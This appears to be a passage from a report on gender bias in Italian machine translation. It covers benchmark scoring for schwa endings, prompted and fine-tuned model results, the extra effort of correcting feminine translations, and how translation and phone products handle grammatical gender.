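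Because people use different endings, the Italian translations contain placeholders, such as one for singular endings and another for plural ones. Researchers can replace these placeholders with asterisks, schwas or any other form. For articles, the placeholder stands for the whole word because *il* and *la* do not share a stem. A second linguist independently labelled 15% of the sentences and agreed almost perfectly with the first (0.94, where 1 is complete agreement).

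For each of the 2,479 words that need a new ending, the test lists a masculine, a feminine and a new form, such as *direttore*, *direttrice* and *direttorə*. "The department chair said they might hire new professors" has four such words, for "the", "chair", "new" and "professors". Suppose a program translates it as *Lə direttorə del dipartimentə ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovi docenti*. The scores would be:

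| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Listed words that appear in any of the three forms, by all listed words | 3/4 = 75% |
| Accuracy | Listed words with the new ending, by those that appear in any form | 2/3 = 67% |
| Coverage-weighted accuracy | Listed words with the new ending, by all listed words | 2/4 = 50% |
| Misuse | Other uses of the new ending, by all listed words | 1/4 = 25% |

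*Dipartimentə* counts as misuse because a department is not a person. *Docenti* is a good translation, but it lowers the coverage because only a form of *professori* counts as a match in the test. Coverage-weighted accuracy is the best single score for comparing programs, but it does not include misuse. Misuse can exceed 100% if a program puts new endings on enough of the wrong words.

### Prompted models in 2024

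Piergentili and colleagues tested four language models with the asterisk and with the two-symbol version of the schwa. Given only an instruction, GPT-4 achieved a coverage-weighted accuracy of 42.6% for the asterisk and 28.2% for the schwa. TowerInstruct produced no new endings. Its published instruction-tuning data contained the schwa only three times, all in English text, and never the asterisk or the plural *ɜ*.

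The researchers then added one, four or eight worked examples. Some prompts showed only the finished translation, while others first gave a masculine version, or both a masculine and a feminine one. The table gives each model's best result.

| Model | Ending and number of examples | Coverage-weighted accuracy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Schwa, 8 | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Mixtral | Asterisk, 4 | 49.0% | 84.3% |
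| TowerInstruct | Schwa, 4 | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Asterisk, 4 | 5.4% | 18.5% |

Even GPT-4 misused the schwa nearly once for every two words that needed it. In one setting with a single example, Mixtral's misuse rate reached 199%, or about two misuses for every such word. Mixtral had apparently learned to replace final vowels without learning which ones to replace. It translated "I hope the shaman can help us" with *sperə* for *spero* ("I hope"), a verb form that never shows gender, and in another sentence it changed *silenzio* ("silence") to *silenziə*.

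This is also why accuracy alone can mislead. A program that puts a schwa on nearly everything will get many words right by luck. All four models are now several generations old.

### Training small models to use the schwa

In August 2025, Mainardi and colleagues tried a simpler task, rewriting gendered Italian sentences with the schwa. They compared prompting with *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task.

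The researchers made 2,278 pairs of sentences, each with a gendered version and a schwa version. The gendered versions came from existing translations of ambiguous English sentences, 1,528 from the MT-GenEval test set and 750 from GeNTE. One of the researchers wrote all the schwa versions by hand, supervised by a linguist. For the MT-GenEval sentences, they used about equal numbers of masculine and feminine versions so that models would learn to replace both.

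They set aside a tenth of the pairs to check progress during training and tested the models on a version of Neo-GATE adapted to their own rules. The prompted models received up to 32 examples. The table shows all the final results.

| Model and parameters | Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Coverage-weighted accuracy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT5, 220 million | Fine-tuned | 84.2% | 79.6% | 67.0% | 16.1% |
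| BLOOM, 560 million | Fine-tuned | 85.4% | 55.7% | 47.6% | 17.4% |
| BLOOMZ, 560 million | Fine-tuned | 85.2% | 55.4% | 47.2% | 17.8% |
| mT0, 580 million | Fine-tuned | 91.5% | 23.9% | 21.8% | 7.9% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Prompted | 86.6% | 35.6% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Prompted | 71.6% | 33.0% | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| IT5, 738 million | Prompted | 75.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| IT5, 220 million | Prompted | 60.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
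| BLOOMZ, 560 million | Prompted | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | Prompted | 69.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| mT0, 580 million | Prompted | 35.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| mT0, 1.2 billion | Prompted | 63.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest model, IT5, did best after fine-tuning, scoring more than twice as high as Ministral, which has about 36 times as many parameters. IT5 was trained specifically on Italian, which may have helped. Prompting worked only for the two models designed for conversation. The other models rarely misused the schwa because they hardly ever wrote one.

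IT5 also depended heavily on the exact format of its training examples. When the researchers left out the opening word *Riformula* ("rephrase") and a technical marker at the end, its score fell from 67.0% to 8.7%.

IT5 scored higher than GPT-4 did the year before (58.8%), but GPT-4's task was harder. GPT-4 had to translate from English and happen to use the words on Neo-GATE's list, whereas IT5 received an Italian sentence that already contained them. On IT5's task, a program that returned every sentence unchanged would have nearly perfect coverage.

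The comparison with Ministral is fairer, since both models rewrote the same sentences, but the fine-tuned models were trained on about 2,000 pairs, while the prompted ones were given at most 32. Their prompt included an instruction to replace gendered endings with a schwa in references to people, but not the researchers' detailed rules. A model that wrote *lə studentə* would therefore lose marks for breaking a rule that was not in its prompt. The results show that fine-tuning is a good way to get a small, cheap model to do this task, but not that it would beat a much stronger model with the full rules in its prompt.

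### Typical mistakes

Mainardi and colleagues read ten random outputs from each model in the final tests. A common mistake was using the schwa where it did not belong, including on nouns for things. One model wrote *l'atletə colombianə* ("the Colombian athlete"), although the singular *atleta* already has the same form for everyone.

Models also put the schwa on only some of the words that needed it, as in *lə miə amicə tedesca è andatə* ("my German friend went"). Four of the five gendered words end in a schwa, but the feminine *tedesca* still presents the friend as a woman. The models had particular trouble when words that had to agree were far apart.

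A per-word score therefore makes the results look better than they would to a non-binary user. Neo-GATE has about three listed words per sentence. If a model got each word right 67% of the time and its mistakes were independent of one another, it would get all three right in only about 30% of three-word sentences (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67). Mistakes probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the real share may be higher, but Mainardi and colleagues did not measure it.

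### Keeping to a person's chosen form

Neither study tested whether a model can use different forms for different people. In *Maria è stanca e Alex è stancə* ("Maria is tired and Alex is tired"), only Alex needs the schwa. Neo-GATE contains no such sentences, so a model that used the schwa for every person could get a perfect score. The training pairs have a similar limitation, because each gendered sentence uses either masculine or feminine forms for everyone.

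A high score also does not show that non-binary people would like the result. Mainardi and colleagues, who did not survey non-binary people about the rules, say they do not intend the rules as instructions for how anyone should speak.

Both studies used separate sentences, so they do not show whether a chatbot would keep using the forms a user prefers during a conversation. Current models are far more capable than those tested and may easily do so for a few replies. A long conversation is harder because the model has to keep using a rare form for the user while writing about other people in the masculine and feminine.

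Researchers could test this by having simulated users tell a chatbot their preferred ending once, then discuss other things for fifty messages, mentioning a sister and a male boss. They would count how often the chatbot used the right ending for the user near the beginning and near the end, and how often it wrongly used that ending for the sister or the boss. Some of the simulated users should choose *-u*, to check whether the chatbot drifts towards the better-known schwa.

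## What the bias costs users and what products do about it

Counting the masculine endings in a program's output doesn't measure how they harm people. A masculine default can misrepresent someone, as when a translated biography turns a woman into a man, or when a program has no form for a non-binary person. Researchers call this a *representational* harm. The default can also give some people a worse service, because a woman whose biography is mistranslated has to spend time correcting it. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) class this as an *allocative* harm, in which one group gets less of something useful, such as time or money.

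The same mistake can cause either harm without the other. If the woman corrects the biography before publishing it, no reader sees a wrong form, but she has done extra work. If she can't read Italian, she does no extra work, but her readers may take her for a man.

Few researchers have studied users directly. Savoldi and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found 105 on gender in machine translation. Only 24 involved people in assessing bias, and in 18 of those, people only judged the programs' output.

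### Correcting translations for women and men

Savoldi and colleagues measured the difference in service by having 88 people correct Google Translate's translations from English. Of these, 74 were professional translators working into Italian, Spanish or German, and 14 were students at an Italian secondary school. Sixty of the 88 worked on Italian.

Each set had 250 sentences to correct for women and 250 for men. When the English left the gender open, different participants corrected the same translation for women and for men. When the English stated the gender, each sentence had a "she" version and a "he" version. Each participant corrected about 30 sentences, half for each gender, and was told to fix only essential errors.

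In the table, each cell gives the feminine figure and then the masculine one.

| Set | Total time | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies, gender stated | 2h 58m / 2h 11m | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, speakers' words about themselves | 2h 33m / 1h 27m | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open | 2h 38m / 0h 57m | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
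| The same, corrected by students | 2h 08m / 0h 29m | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender open | 2h 13m / 1h 13m | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| German, biographies, gender open | 2h 12m / 0h 30m | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed about three times as many edits. (The paper's introduction says four times, but its averages are 12.7 and 4.0.) The gap was smallest when the English stated the gender, as expected from the laboratory tests.

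The students mostly corrected gender and left other errors alone, so their results show the effect of gender most clearly. They changed 242 sentences when making the text feminine and only 38 when making it masculine. The professionals changed 70 when making it masculine, probably because they also improved the wording.

The times probably exaggerate the gap in total work. An unchanged sentence counts as zero minutes, although somebody had to read it, and far more of the masculine sentences were unchanged.

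In the biographies with open gender, participants also had to change the wording for everyone else whose gender was unknown, including groups such as "some of the patients". A woman correcting her own biography might leave the patients in the masculine plural, which the Accademia della Crusca would support. Her situation is closer to the set in which speakers talk about themselves, where the feminine still took 76% longer than the masculine and needed about two and a half times as many edits.

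The experiment could also overstate the burden on users, because every sentence contained at least one gendered word, which is realistic for a CV but not for a recipe. But the participants knew which gender to use, and most were professionals, so ordinary users might need longer than they did, or miss some errors and publish them. The results cover only Google Translate as it was in 2024, and only masculine and feminine forms.

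### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues estimated what a customer would pay a translator for the same corrections in Italian. They assumed a full rate of €0.09 per word and an average set of 5,629 English words.

Under one common scheme, the translator gets 35% of the full rate for fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% for 10 to 20. The professionals averaged 10.9 edits for the feminine and 4.6 for the masculine, so the feminine version would cost €202.63, 14% more than the masculine version at €177.30. Under another scheme, the price depends only on the length of the text, so both versions would cost €177.30 and the translator would not be paid for the extra edits.

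The 14% depends heavily on the threshold of 10 edits, which the feminine average only just exceeds. In two of the three Italian sets, the feminine versions needed only about 8 edits per 100 words. If the translator billed each set separately, only the biographies with open gender would cost more in the feminine. The difference in working time is better evidence of a cost than these hypothetical bills.

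### Automatic scores and users' effort

Developers usually look for gender bias with automatic scores rather than by timing people, so Savoldi and colleagues also compared each machine translation with a feminine and a masculine human translation using BLEU, which measures word overlap. For biographies whose English text left the gender open, the Italian translations scored an average of 30.6 against the feminine versions and 39.8 against the masculine ones. When the English stated the gender, the scores were 42.9 and 44.9.

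BLEU thus detected the lean towards the masculine, and it ranked the three Italian sets in the same order as the professionals' extra work did. But it was a poor guide to the extra work on individual sentences. The gap in BLEU correlated only weakly with the gaps in edits (−0.19) and time (−0.18), while the gaps in edits and time correlated at 0.54 with each other. The first two correlations are negative because a higher BLEU score is better, while more edits or time is worse. A developer could use BLEU to notice a bias, but not to estimate how much effort it causes.

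No later experiment seems to have timed users in this way with newer systems. The closest recent work concerns organisations that already avoid the masculine generic in Italian and need German translations. Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Gender* that poor translations of such wording create extra correction work.

Di Natale and colleagues asked two language models to translate 272 Italian sentences, based on official and legal texts, into German that was not limited to women and men. When the Italian used a paired form such as *il lavoratore o la lavoratrice* ("the male or female worker"), DeepSeek-V3 found a suitable German form 44% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did so 67% of the time. An editor would still have to fix at least a third of these phrases, but the researchers did not measure how long that would take.

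### Translation products

In 2018, Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine Italian translations of single words, but it offered both forms for whole sentences only from Turkish into English, according to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*.

By June 2026, Google's help page described alternatives for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The page does not list the languages, so it is unclear whether Italian sentences are included. When the feature works, the feminine and masculine versions appear under a notice, ordered alphabetically by label, so the feminine comes first in English. There is no third option, although Google said in its 2018 announcement that it was thinking about how to handle non-binary gender.

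Microsoft introduced alternatives for whole Italian sentences in Bing in March 2023. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) explains how the feature works:

1. A program looks for people in the English sentence and checks whether anything reveals their gender. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", the lawyer is a woman, but the driver could have any gender.
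2. If someone's gender is open, the software rewrites the gendered words in its first translation to produce several candidates.
3. It removes candidates in which the words don't agree properly.
4. The translation model scores the rest, and Bing shows the best one as the alternative.

Microsoft called the feminine and masculine versions a "first step". Its announcement gives no figures for how often the software overlooks ambiguous gender or produces a faulty alternative.

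Apple's Translate app has the most flexible system, but it does not cover Italian. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* describes a feature that lets users choose a gender for each person in a sentence. It arrived with iOS 17 and works from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Apple released Italian data for testing such systems but not for training them. The paper leaves neutral forms to future research. The Translate instructions in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 do not mention a gender option for any language.

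These pages describe what the features should do, which can differ a lot from what users get. When Rescigno and colleagues tested Google's translations in 2019, the alternatives it offered for single words had not changed its default in whole sentences. The people who corrected Google's translations for Savoldi and colleagues saw only one version of each sentence, so that experiment did not test whether showing two would have saved them work. Repeating it with both versions on the screen could test this.

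### Phone settings

Phones also address their users directly in greetings, reminders and error messages. Apple's *Unlock the power of grammatical agreement* (2023), a talk for app developers, shows that an iPhone can adapt this text to the user's chosen "term of address", with examples that include Italian. A woman who chooses the feminine should therefore see feminine endings throughout the system.

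Developers can also use Apple's tools in their own apps, with masculine, feminine and neutral settings. In English, the neutral setting produces "they". The talk does not show what it produces in Italian, where avoiding gender may require rewording the sentence. If none of these settings fits, developers can define a new one by listing its pronouns, according to Apple's documentation. That works well in English, but a list of pronouns would not specify how to end *stanco* ("tired") for a user who prefers the schwa.

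Google added a similar tool for app developers in Android 14. According to Android Developers' *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender*, an app can ask for the user's grammatical gender and show feminine, masculine or neuter text. Developers have to write each version themselves, so the setting has no effect in an app with only one. It also applies only to the person using the phone, not to other people mentioned in the app.

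PiunikaWeb's *Android 14 will let you set how apps address you system-wide* reported that a test version of Android let users choose once how all their apps address them, with feminine, masculine, neutral and custom options. These descriptions don't show how many Italian apps include the extra text.

### Chat assistants

When a chat assistant asks an Italian user "Are you sure?", it can use the masculine *Sei sicuro?* or the feminine *Sei sicura?* There seems to be little public evidence of how often today's leading assistants use each form. Neither the French study of chatbots' answers nor the Italian tests of stereotypes covered how the models address the user.

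Measuring this would be fairly easy, because Italian users often reveal their gender unintentionally, as in *sono stanca* ("I am tired", feminine). Researchers could compare an assistant's replies before and after such a message. Asking *Sei sicuro?* ("Are you sure?", masculine) at the start of the conversation would show a masculine default, while asking it after *sono stanca* would usually be a mistake, since the user had already used the feminine.

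### Four ways to translate one email

Suppose someone wants to translate this email into Italian: "Hi Sam, you've been invited to dinner on Friday. I'm happy you're coming. My colleague will pick you up." The English doesn't specify the gender of Sam, the writer or the colleague.

| Person | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | *sei stato invitato* | *sei stata invitata* | *hai un invito* ("you have an invitation") |
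| The writer | *sono contento* | *sono contenta* | *mi fa piacere* ("it pleases me") |
| The colleague | *il mio collega* | *la mia collega* | *una persona che lavora con me* ("a person who works with me") |

A program with a masculine default would use the masculine column for everyone. This is quick if all three are men. Otherwise the writer has to correct the email, or may miss the mistake and send it.

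Showing an all-masculine and an all-feminine version works well if an email mentions only one man or one woman. With three people, there are eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), and the two versions cover only two of them. If a woman is writing to a man, neither version is right. Apple's system avoids this by giving one translation with a separate choice for each person, so an email that mentions ten people needs ten choices instead of 1,024 versions.

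The program could also ask about gender before translating. It could save the writer's gender for future emails, as a phone does, but would still have to ask about Sam and the colleague. Asking works only if the user knows the answer. If Sam received the English email and wanted to read it in Italian, Sam might not know the colleague's gender.

Neutral wording requires no answer, and it avoids choosing between masculine and feminine for a non-binary colleague. *Mi fa piacere* is natural, but *una persona che lavora con me* sounds stiff in a friendly email. Android Developers warn that neutral phrasing can change the tone of a message. Sometimes a small change is enough. The American Translators Association's *A short guide to gender inclusiveness in Italian translations* replaces the masculine *Sei soddisfatto del tuo acquisto?* ("Are you satisfied with your purchase?") with *Il tuo acquisto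 ti soddisfa?* ("Does your purchase satisfy you?"), which is just as short.

A good program would probably combine these methods. It could use the writer's saved preference for *contento* or *contenta*, choose neutral wording for Sam, and offer a choice for the colleague.
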